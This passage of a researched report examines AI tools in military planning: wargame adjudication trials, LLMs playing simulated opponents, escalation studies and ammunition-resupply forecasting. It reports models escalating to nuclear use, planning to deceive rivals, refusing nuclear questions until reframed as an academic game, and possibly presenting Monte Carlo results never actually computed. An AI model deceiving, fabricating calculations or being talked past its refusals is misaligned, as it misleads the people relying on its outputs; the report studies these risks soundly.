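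The human score of 48% was probably low partly because the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems that crossed several domains, and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background material, which the best tools retained in full but the humans often forgot or misremembered. This is an advantage for software, since crises also produce unfamiliar documents and leave little time to read them. But the score is a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on its usual work with its usual systems.

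DASH-2 and DASH-3 tested different tasks with different tools, so their results do not show that AI plans went from unreliable to nearly perfect within two months. The complaint about DASH-2 concerned the AI plans in general, while the 97% figure is for one tool. The trials also did little to test how the developers' tools handled weather, the subject of the general's example. The simulation could not fully represent weather in any of the 2025 trials, so staff inserted effects such as airfield closures by hand.

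Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in fact) in DASH-3, but a plan without them can still use the wrong sensor. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund judged that none of the tools were ready for operational use.

Writing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and small error rates add up across the steps. If each step were right 97% of the time, with independent errors that no later step caught, the whole chain would be right about 67% of the time. In May 2026 the Air Force began to join the steps in an experiment named MASH. According to U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, MASH combined tools from the earlier trials so that one identified what was on the battlefield,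 another matched forces to it and a third generated plans. One officer said the tools completed five or six tasks in the time his team had needed for one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) described the data analysis as still under way, so MASH has not yet shown how often errors pass from one tool to the next.

A later DASH trial moved to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and software measured the crews' work in real time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability figures for this trial. A single pass mark would suit such problems badly, because two sound plans may involve different risks.

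### One turn at the staff college

Adjudicating a wargame gives a language model more power than drafting a plan does, because its rulings determine the situation in which the players make their next decisions. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* gives an unusually detailed public account of such a game, an AI-assisted wargame that 32 officers ran at the college on 12 November 2025. They formed two groups and played a joint task force trying to restore access to the sea in the Indo-Pacific against a well-armed enemy. Instructors and students at the college, including members of the two groups, wrote the account, so it is well informed but not independent.

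The officers used an agent on Vantage, an Army data platform. Its context window could hold 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Faculty and students had loaded the agent with the scenario, military doctrine, descriptions of enemy forces and probability tables for missile attacks. They also drew a lettered and numbered grid over the map because language models are weak at spatial reasoning.

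At the start of a turn, each staff section entered its units' planned actions in a spreadsheet, using a fixed format for the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. An operator then sent these rows to the agent with a short prompt that included the facts the commander needed for upcoming decisions.

To judge a missile attack, the agent was supposed to use the tables, which gave probabilities of kill between 10% and 38% depending on the target. If Blue fires eight missiles and each has an independent 10% chance of a kill, the chance of at least one kill is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. At 38% per missile, it is 1 − 0.62⁸, or 98%. An agent that uses the wrong row can therefore get the odds badly wrong and still describe the attack plausibly.

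The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, where units now stood, how much fuel remained and what the staff had learned about the enemy, along with a table of losses. The table might show average Blue ship losses of 25% per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

The officers then spent 60 to 90 seconds checking the result. They made the enemy more lethal when the agent underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once, stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move, and re-entered background material when the conversation exceeded the context window. Earlier versions of the set-up had favoured Blue to an unacceptable degree. The officers' corrections kept the game credible, but they also show that the agent departed from the tables it had been given. Officers could catch a number they already suspected was wrong in 90 seconds,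 but they had much too little time to recalculate a thousand words of results.

A full turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The two AI-assisted groups completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while teams using traditional methods managed one or two each. Small Wars Journal describes this as a fivefold increase, but the AI-assisted groups averaged 4.5 turns each, which is 2.25 to 4.5 times as many as a traditional team. That is still a large gain for a staff that often has time for only one wargame. Some of the gain may have come from the standard spreadsheet and prepared templates, which would also help a human umpire.

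In turn 6 the agent reported a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning sustainment had not noticed. This is probably the most useful result of the day, partly because staff can easily check such a warning by adding expected deliveries to the current stock and subtracting expected use. Checking a false alarm would take a few minutes, while a real shortage could stop the operation. The account does not mention whether anyone did a separate calculation, or how many false alarms the agent raised and shortages it missed. The warning shows that the agent can help a tired staff, but a single case is not enough evidence to leave the fuel accounts to it.

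### Whether nine turns became 900

The college claims that the nine turns were worth 900 traditional ones because the group ran hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations inside each turn. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with different random numbers to show the range of possible results. For the missile attack, a program would draw a random number for each of the eight missiles, count the kills, and repeat the whole attack hundreds of times.

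The account suggests that the language model wrote at least some of the distributions itself without performing the draws, although it does not rule out a calculation tool inside Vantage. It lists five components of the system: the agent with its reference material, the grid, the spreadsheet, the prompts and a shared Google Drive. None is a simulator, and the account does not describe the agent writing and running code. A language model without such a tool can still produce a convincing average, spread and histogram for 100 iterations, because its training data contains many such tables.

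Staff can check whether a system's percentages came from a real simulation by asking for the code, the list of individual results and the seed (the number that starts the random sequence), which together let them repeat the run exactly. If the system cannot supply these, the percentages are the model's estimates, and players should treat them as they would an umpire's opinion.

Even genuine draws would not make nine turns equivalent to 900. In a new turn, the players see what has happened and make new decisions. Repeated draws hold the decisions fixed and vary only the luck, so they can't show that Red would have attacked the port instead. They also repeat any error in the inputs. Suppose the model puts average ship losses at 25% when the right figure, given the number of incoming missiles, is 40%. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of 100 draws would fall within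 about a point of 25%. The officers at the college had to correct this kind of underestimate, and more draws would only have made it look more certain. Draws can show how much luck could change a result, which is a good reason to have a simulator do them properly.

### Structured rules and simulators

In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran an experiment called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* to test how much freedom a language model should have in a wargame. In the first phase, AI played the whole game alone. It told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. In the second phase, people played with AI help, and the AI was better at teaching the rules than applying them. For the third phase, the organisers rewrote the rules in structured formats. Instead of a paragraph about movement in mud, for example, a model might receive separate fields for the unit type,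 terrain and movement cost. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports significant improvements in the AI's adherence to the rules and the clarity of its rulings.

The centre gives no error counts, and the people had more practice by the third phase. The result is still informative because its direction matches what happened at the staff college, where earlier versions without structured inputs had also done worse. The AI's narrative was coherent in the same phase where its procedure failed, so a coherent narrative is a poor test of an adjudicator. NATO has since moved cautiously. According to Magnuson (2026), by June 2026 it had used AI on a small scale to help organise one major exercise, and its leaders wanted to use it more.

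At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's GenWar Lab, simulation software decides outcomes, not the language model. Players describe what they want to do in plain English, and the model helps them turn it into orders. Once they confirm the orders, the software simulates them and the result appears in the chat. One of the lab's tools, GenWar Sim, runs on AFSIM, an existing simulation framework, and returns an answer in about a minute. If a result looks wrong, players can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

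Under this arrangement, the model may mistranslate an order, which is why the confirmation step matters, and the simulation itself may be wrong or too crude. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, the lab's staff describe the one-minute answer as much less detailed than a traditional modelling study, which takes three to twelve months, and as useful mainly for better-informed discussion.

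The US Air Force's WarMatrix gives people a larger role. It debuted in March 2026 in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants. Physics-based models and simulations informed the rulings and AI sped up the analysis, but human judgement remained central to adjudication. The system also recorded decisions and the evidence behind them, so analysts could trace a result afterwards. Participants played just over six moves, each representing 24 hours, which is a far slower pace than the staff college's nine turns in an afternoon. However, the college was teaching students, while the Air Force wanted findings for its most senior leaders. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) calls the outcomes realistic without comparing them with any outside standard.

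Seminars at the US Army War College had mixed results from games with strict rules because students spent their effort on the rules instead of the subject. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars instead used language models to speed up a looser style of adjudication (War Room, 2026). This may be the better choice for classroom discussion, where a strange ruling can still start a useful argument. A strange ruling is a bigger problem when it informs a decision about which ships to buy.

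### How often an AI judge disagrees with itself

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how an AI adjudicator's freedom in setting difficulty affects outcomes. He used 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident. In that exercise, players state the odds that an action will work, the adjudicator sets a difficulty, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls fixed and changed only how the difficulty was set, so any change in an outcome came from the adjudicator.

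Under the rulebook, the difficulty comes from a formula:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

A player who claims a 60% chance of success faces a difficulty of 9. The rules then raise the die roll by up to three points for good arguments, lower it by up to three for bad ones, and adjust it for resources. In one case the die showed 10 and the rules added 2, so the action succeeded with 12. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed to judge the same action from scratch, it set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

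Epstein compared outcomes decided by the rulebook, by AI judges that adjusted the rulebook's result, by AI judges that ruled freely, and by the median ruling of a panel of four AI judges that also ruled freely. He then had two of the judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5, repeat their work.

| Method | Who sets the difficulty | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |
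|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | A fixed formula | None | None |
| Adjusted rulebook | An AI judge, starting from the formula | About 5% | 3% to 6% |
| Free ruling | An AI judge alone | 10% to 12% | 14% to 16% |
| Panel | The median of four AI judges | 11% | Not measured |

Replacing one company's model with another's added only about three percentage points to the inconsistency the judges already showed on their own. With nine games, that difference is too uncertain to rely on. A wargame designer can therefore gain more stability by limiting what the judge may do than by looking for a better one.

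Differences of this size matter because a game's result usually depends on several rulings. If it depends on ten, each with an independent 15% chance of changing on a second run, the chance that all ten stay the same is about 20%. With a 4% chance of each changing, that rises to about 66%. In Epstein's data, one of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings across the nine games, and it changed when any of the repeated judges ruled again. Another finding rested on 190 rulings and changed in only one game of one repeat.

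The usual warning signs did not reveal the panel's departures from the rulebook. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out and the total number of successes rose by only 8, so an organiser who looked only at the overall success rate would have seen almost no change. Wide disagreement within the panel did not identify the rulings most likely to differ from the rulebook's. The judges could also answer that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

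The study measures only how consistent the rulings are, and consistent rulings can still be wrong. Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same actions, and his rulebook builds on the player's own claim about the odds, whereas a military table should rest on test data. Because the players followed a script, the results also don't show how a changed ruling would alter later moves, which could make two runs of a live game diverge further.

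### Who should do what

Together, the trials favour using the language model before and after the outcome of a turn is calculated, but not for the calculation itself. The model can read the commander's intent, suggest courses of action, turn plain English into structured orders and explain the result. Ordinary software should track units, positions and fuel, and reject moves that break the rules. A simulator should calculate physical outcomes such as missile hits and make any random draws, using a recorded seed. Where no good simulation exists, the next best choice is a table that the model may adjust within limits, giving a reason for each adjustment. People should confirm the orders before the calculation and be able to overrule the result.

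Epstein's experiment is good evidence that fixed rules make rulings more repeatable, though it covers a single exercise. NATO and the staff college both found in their trials that structure reduced procedural mistakes, but neither published counts. None of these trials compared a simulator with a language model on battles whose true outcome was known, so they do not show that simulators are more accurate. The case for simulators is that an analyst can inspect their equations, run them again and find out which assumption produced a result. A language model's explanation does not reliably show what produced its ruling, since the model can write an equally fluent explanation for the opposite ruling.

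Strict rules also have a drawback, because they cover only the situations their designers foresaw, and one purpose of a wargame is to discover situations nobody expected. If a player proposes to bribe the harbour master instead of attacking the port, AFSIM's flight models cannot determine the result. Somebody has to judge it, and a language model can produce a quick first assessment. Epstein suggests separating such judgements from the mechanical results and publishing how much of the outcome depends on them. A wargame could do this with a short note stating that the fuel figures came from the ledger, the ship losses from the simulator and the harbour master's response from the language model. A commander could then see which conclusions would still hold under a different umpire.

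The simulators are weakest at modelling human behaviour. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for Blue. Niewood thinks AI personas of commanders and operators might help, and the Air Force plans to use the same tools for Red (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

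## Simulating the opponent

In the Arden exercise, someone must decide whether Red shells the floating bridge, ambushes the fuel trucks or holds back. A few officers or analysts who have studied the enemy usually play Red. Software can replace them by following a script, applying a strategy it learned in a simulator or using a language model to play the role. These methods are designed for different purposes, so a simulated opponent can work as its designers intended and still behave very differently from the enemy.

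### How designers build an artificial Red

A scripted opponent follows rules that people write in advance, such as "if Blue bridges the river, shell the bridge within two hours". The rules reflect their writers' understanding of enemy doctrine. Staff can read them and replay the game exactly. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on software that writes and checks operational plans, credits rule-based systems with these strengths but notes that their rules often don't cover open-ended tactics. For example, if Blue moves its fuel by civilian ferry and no rule mentions ferries, Red does not respond.

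In reinforcement learning, the software plays many games in a simulator and adjusts its weights so that moves that led to a high reward become more likely. Suppose the developers give Red, the simulated opponent, one point for each fuel truck it destroys and deduct three for each gun it loses. An ambush that destroys four trucks and loses one gun scores 4 − 3 = 1, so Red learns to attack. If the developers deduct five points for a gun instead, the same ambush scores −1 and Red learns to stay hidden. Red also learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated guns never run out of shells, it may fire all day.

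Some simulated opponents use game theory to find a strategy that no reply can exploit. Suppose Blue can guard either the port or the bridge. Losing the port costs Blue three days of supply, losing the bridge costs one day, and Red cannot damage a guarded target. Red's safest strategy is to attack the port a quarter of the time and the bridge otherwise, because Blue then expects to lose 0.75 days whichever it guards. Blue's safest reply is to guard the port three-quarters of the time. But if the real enemy's doctrine is to always attack the port, Blue should always guard it and lose nothing. A staff that trained only against the unexploitable Red would needlessly leave the port unguarded a quarter of the time.

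A language model can play the opponent from a written briefing, without a reward or a rulebook. Designers give it a role, the enemy's goals and doctrine, the latest intelligence and usually a list of permitted actions. Each turn, the software adds what has happened and the model writes its next move. The model imitates how people in that role appear in its training text, but developers also train it to give answers that human raters find helpful and harmless, which can interfere with this imitation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of how the prompt's language affects nine models in a fictional crisis, notes that several refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. All nine took part once the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game.

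| Opponent | What it optimises or imitates | What would count as realism |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted rules | The writers' account of enemy doctrine | Red makes the moves that the enemy's doctrine and past exercises would lead staff to expect |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward earned in a simulator | The reward matches what the enemy values, and the simulator matches the battlefield |
| Language model | Text about how such people behave, altered by later training | Red makes the choices that the actual commander and staff would make with the same information |

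An opponent's strength is a poor guide to how human it seems. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played an ordinary video game against three kinds of opponent, with 90 rounds for each. The scripted opponent won 12 rounds, but only one person picked it as the most human-like. Five people picked an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, which won only one round. The other nine picked a hybrid in which a language model planned and reinforcement learning carried out the plan. The hybrid also won the most rounds, 23, but its average rating for human-likeness was no better than neutral.

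### Whether the models escalate

Most research on language models as opponents has concentrated on escalation. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models showed some form of escalation that was hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a model launched a nuclear attack.

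In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

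At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. If its six wins had been spread at random over the 12 games, the chance of all six falling in games with deadlines would be about 3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne could not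 fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A designer who tests an AI opponent only in open-ended games could be badly surprised by how it plays in an exercise with a fixed end.

The rules of Payne's game probably explain some of the escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. A model that made concessions would usually lose territory, and the territory score leaves out harms such as civilian deaths. The briefings also described one leader as a risk-taker and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another with the same briefings, which is good evidence that the briefings did not fully determine their behavior. This difference doesn't show how the models would play if escalation didn't tend to gain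 them territory.

Escalation can also mean accepting more harm to civilians. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models sometimes breached the laws of war by targeting civilian objects, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average casualty value of the chosen strikes, a score for expected harm to civilians, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

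These results are alarming for a system that advises Blue but harder to interpret for one that plays Red, because some real enemies attack civilians, and a Red that always obeyed the law might leave Blue's medical planners unprepared. Rivera and colleagues, Payne and Drinkall studied games that models played among themselves. Their results show that models can escalate, but not whether people would have escalated less in the same games or what any real government would do.

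### How much the prompt decides

A few words in the briefing can change how aggressive Red is. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They ran each version ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

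| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt asks for a strategy that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt asks for a de-escalation strategy | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation wording added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and reduced the number of nuclear actions to zero, from about six across the ten original runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, but their results do suggest that users can restrain an adviser with a small change to the prompt. If one sentence can also more than halve the aggression of an artificial opponent, a finding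 that "Red escalated" may mostly reflect the prompt's wording.

Larger and newer models are also sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more when prompts primed them for coercion, and prompts that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation.

Lowering the temperature does not remove this sensitivity. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers in each simulation and scored all 190 pairs for inconsistency, where 0 means identical and 1 usually means unrelated. In a separate check, swapping words for synonyms gave a score of 0.08, while changing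 the meaning gave 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of different advice, and all five models gave answers that differed in meaning.

With the temperature at zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more variation than the usual sampling randomness did. The models tested are old, but designers can easily repeat the test on a current one by running the same game with several paraphrases of the briefing. Some variation is welcome in an opponent because real commanders are not fully predictable, but it becomes a problem when staff run the game once and treat Red's move as the enemy's likely choice.

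### Comparisons with human players

A model that escalates may only be doing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the US and China in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models, which simulated teams in the same game. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but this varied by model and by move.

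Lamparth and colleagues also described to the models the people they were simulating, but even descriptions as extreme as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated team discussions were implausibly harmonious. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants Red to represent a particular general. However, the study did not directly test artificial opponents, because both the experts and the models played American decision-makers.

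In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. MBA students in the US had played four crisis simulations, with a group of students for each country or organisation. The models received the same background material and chose from the same options. They picked the students' action between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

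Each choice had three to six options, so random picking would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, then, the models matched the students about as often as chance would. Some of the mismatch may come from differences among students, since a second group might not have agreed with the first either. Students are also a weak stand-in for experienced officials.

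The models in that study mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models openly planned to deceive their rivals. The studies used different models and very different games, so neither style is a fixed property of language models, and a designer has to check how a model reasons in the game it will play.

Models do better at predicting how people respond to a change. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate participants in three earlier foreign-policy experiments, including one that tested whether people like a proposal less when they think an adversary wrote it. In groups, the experimental change moved simulated and human decisions in the same direction in five of six comparisons, though the simulations could get the size of the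 effect wrong. Chance would produce a result at least that good about 11% of the time, so the group result alone is modest evidence. The simulations also matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals. GPT-4o may have been trained on the original findings, since the experiments date from 2022.

If the pattern holds, a language model is more useful for comparing two versions of a scenario than for predicting what players will do in either one. For example, it might correctly show that a public ultimatum makes Red's advisers more hawkish, but not how likely they are to attack.

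### Why nobody can check Red against the real enemy

None of these studies compares a model with a real adversary's decisions, and such a comparison is rarely possible. Wars between major powers are uncommon, and each happens only once, so nobody can observe how often the same leaders would have chosen differently. Governments keep their deliberations secret and sometimes send false signals. Past crises make poor tests because the models' training data includes accounts of how they ended. China is especially difficult for American planners because it has not recently fought a major regional war that they could observe, as the retired general David Deptula pointed out at the event Losey covered.

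Choosing a model from the enemy's country does not solve the problem. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* reports that models from Chinese developers escalate differently from Western ones. This difference may reflect their training data or their developers' choices, and it is not evidence that the models act like Chinese commanders.

Staff can test smaller predictions. Before each patrol near a disputed reef, they could record the model's forecast of how the other side's ships will respond and compare it with what happens. A hundred forecasts would show whether the model does better than a simple rule such as "the same as last time". Even a model that passed might be wrong about an invasion, because different people would make the decisions and the stakes would be much higher.

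### The dispute over AI players

The strongest practical argument for artificial opponents is that they can play far more games than people can. Payne suggests that models could play thousands of games across varied scenarios. If Red would make a particular surprising move in one game out of 20, there is a 77% chance that it would never occur in five games with human players, while it would occur about 50 times in 1,000 automated games. The extra games help only if the model can make that move.

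Large numbers of runs are most useful when designers also vary their assumptions about the enemy. They can play the same Blue plan against a cautious Red, a reckless Red and a Red that is short of fuel. If Blue runs out of trucks against all three, the staff have found a weakness in the plan that they can act on without an accurate forecast of the enemy.

Software can also make a headquarters less dependent on the few people available to play Red, who may bring the same habits to every game. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that AI-generated adversaries would expose young officers to more realistic and changeable opponents. They also call for clear doctrine, trained instructors and continuing evaluation. Training is a sensible place to start because a simulated opponent can teach officers to adapt even if it doesn't predict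 how a real enemy would behave. But a headquarters that replaces its Red players with one model will face that model's habits in every run, instead of the habits of several people.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play matrix wargames as experts do. In these games, players can propose almost any action and argue for why it would work. Cohen points out that human players have personal grudges and favourites, forget things, and care about survival as well as victory. Analysts often learn more from how these players reach a decision than from who wins. Cohen also doubts that a model would reliably keep a secret during a game.

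The evidence supports Cohen's main point, though "ever" is too strong given how fast models are changing. Descriptions of individual players made no significant difference in the 2024 experiment. Payne found that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played. He cites this to reassure readers that the leaders' profiles did not dictate the results, but it is a problem for a designer who needs Red to act like one of those leaders. The choice of model may matter more than the biography in the prompt. Forgetting is easier to imitate because software can delete old reports from Red's context window, though nobody knows which reports a real staff would forget.

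### The Air Force's plans and the Mindgame tournament

The US Air Force is going ahead despite these doubts. In November 2025, according to Losey, it asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame and respond in real time. The agents would play against one another or against people, or join human teams. A year later, Niewood cautioned that adversaries "may think differently than we do" and may put different limits on their technology. He said the Air Force was working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI in war.

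The service plans to use the same tools for Red as for Blue. If the model that wrote Blue's plan also plays Red, it may overlook the same weakness twice, making the plan look sounder than it is. The choice of models can also change the course of a game. In one of Payne's scenarios, about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in the same scenario, and their game ended after 16 turns. Each pairing played only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The Air Force could limit both problems by using models from different developers for Red and running each game with several of them. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses another concern for the service, the tendency of models to escalate when the stakes are open-ended.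 Schneider also co-wrote the 2024 escalation study and the comparison with experts.

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament pits service members, government civilians and contractors against software from Strategy Robot in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the software uses game theory to generate moves and adjust them during play, and that the organisers stress it does not follow a script. A separate language model helps the human players review their decisions afterwards.

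The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no final results yet. Wins and losses will show how strong the software is against the people who volunteered to face it. To find out whether it is also a better training partner than a scripted opponent, the organisers would need to have similar players practise against one or the other, then test both groups against the same experienced human Red.

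## Forecasting demand and planning resupply

Staff can check a supply forecast within days by comparing the rounds they expected a battery to fire with the rounds it fired, whereas nobody can check a simulated enemy against the real one before a war. Logistics should therefore offer the best evidence on AI decision support, but so far it offers less than it could. US auditors have found inaccurate forecasts and poorly managed stocks, and results from actual use have been published for few of the newer AI tools.

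### From counting rounds to sending trucks

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use ammunition resupply for US Army artillery as one of their two main cases. Maven has sped up the Army's targeting, so guns may run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Nobody has built the system they propose, although the Army is developing some of its parts. The system would support a planning chain of five steps, which suit different methods.

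| Step | Method that suits it | What the software would do for the artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate stocks and consumption | Database records and arithmetic, with a language model to read free-text reports | Keep a current count of rounds at batteries, at depots and on the road |
| Forecast demand | Statistical forecasting, adjusted for planned operations | Combine past use with the targets that staff plan to attack |
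| Set reorder points | A statistical formula | Update a draft ammunition order as stocks and fire plans change |
| Assign transport | Mathematical optimisation | Match rounds to trucks, crews and usable roads |
| Revise after losses | A new optimisation run, with a language model to explain the changes | Replan when a convoy is late or destroyed |

The software would need current data on all of these, including the security of each road and the availability of escorts. Officers now collect much of it by voice, email and chat, so access to unit data is again the main obstacle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to produce a delivery plan in minutes once it has the data. Staff could use the time saved to react sooner or compare more options.

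This estimate relies on a comparison with parcel companies. The comparison is good for the transport step, although UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge. It is weaker for the forecasting step, because a parcel company schedules parcels that customers have already booked, while an artillery staff has to order rounds before anyone knows how many the guns will need.

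The proposal also brings new risks. Commanders who see software produce a plan in minutes may cut so many planning staff that the headquarters can't manage when the software fails. A model may also make mistakes in conditions unlike those in its training data, and few tools exist to warn the operator.

### Wrong stock records

US Army units report their stock on hand, rate of use and expected need over the next 24 to 72 hours in a logistics status report, or LOGSTAT. The U.S. Army's *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight* says that observers at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana put the reporting status of brigades' LOGSTATs below 48% over six consecutive training rotations. That figure is old, but the U.S. Army's *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* describes late and inaccurate reports as a constant complaint in reviews at the combat training centres, where they lead to emergency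 resupply.

Despite faster targeting, the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose exercises made Maven famous, had recurring trouble tracking how much ammunition it had left. Its logisticians concluded that they could not forecast needs accurately without knowing what the guns had already fired, according to the U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive*.

The Army's Software Factory is working on a digital LOGSTAT tool called LOG TAK, which should reduce copying errors. Where units still send free text, a language model can turn a message like "two pallets left, one truck hit" into database fields. Ordinary software should then compare the new count with the previous one. If a battery had 900 rounds yesterday and fired 200, a report of 70 probably has a missing zero, and someone should call the battery before the system orders anything.

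### The reorder point

A reorder point is the stock level at which staff should order more. It has to cover expected use until the delivery arrives, plus a safety margin for days when use is above average:

reorder point = d × L + z × σ × √L

Here d is mean daily use, L is the lead time in days (the wait between order and delivery), σ is the standard deviation of daily use, and z depends on how much cover the staff want. For 95% cover, z is about 1.645. Suppose a battery fires 200 rounds a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60, and deliveries take three days:

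200 × 3 + 1.645 × 60 × √3 ≈ 600 + 171 = 771

Staff should therefore order when stock falls to 771 rounds. "95% cover" means the stock would last until delivery in about 95 of 100 such waits, assuming daily use roughly follows a bell curve, one day's use does not affect the next, and the trucks arrive on time.

A modest error in the stock record uses up much of the safety margin. If the battery has fired 100 rounds that nobody reported, the record shows 771 when the true stock is 671. The margin shrinks from 171 rounds to 71, and the cover falls from 95% to about 75%. The formula's result doesn't reflect this drop because it is calculated from the recorded count.

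### When the fighting starts

Suppose an attack raises use to 320 rounds a day just after staff place the order. The 771 rounds last about 2.4 days, so the guns are empty for roughly 14 hours before the trucks arrive. Over the three days the battery needs 960 rounds and is 189 short. Under the old forecast, the chance of needing that many was less than 1 in 3,000.

The arithmetic was right, but the data came from a calmer period. The safety margin covers ordinary variation around 200 rounds a day, but the attack raised the average itself. Daily updates correct the forecast only slowly. If the forecast is a 30-day average, three days at 320 rounds raise it from 200 to 212. A machine-learning model can use more factors than an average, but if its training data contains no heavy fighting, it has little basis for predicting how much ammunition heavy fighting uses.

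Two further errors make the shortage worse. The first is assuming that each day's use is independent, when heavy days tend to follow heavy days. In the extreme case, where all three days are equally heavy or equally light, the reorder point rises from 771 to about 896. The second is treating consumption as demand. A battery with no rounds fires none, so its recorded consumption drops and the software lowers its forecast just when the battery needs more. The system should therefore record unmet requests as well as rounds fired.

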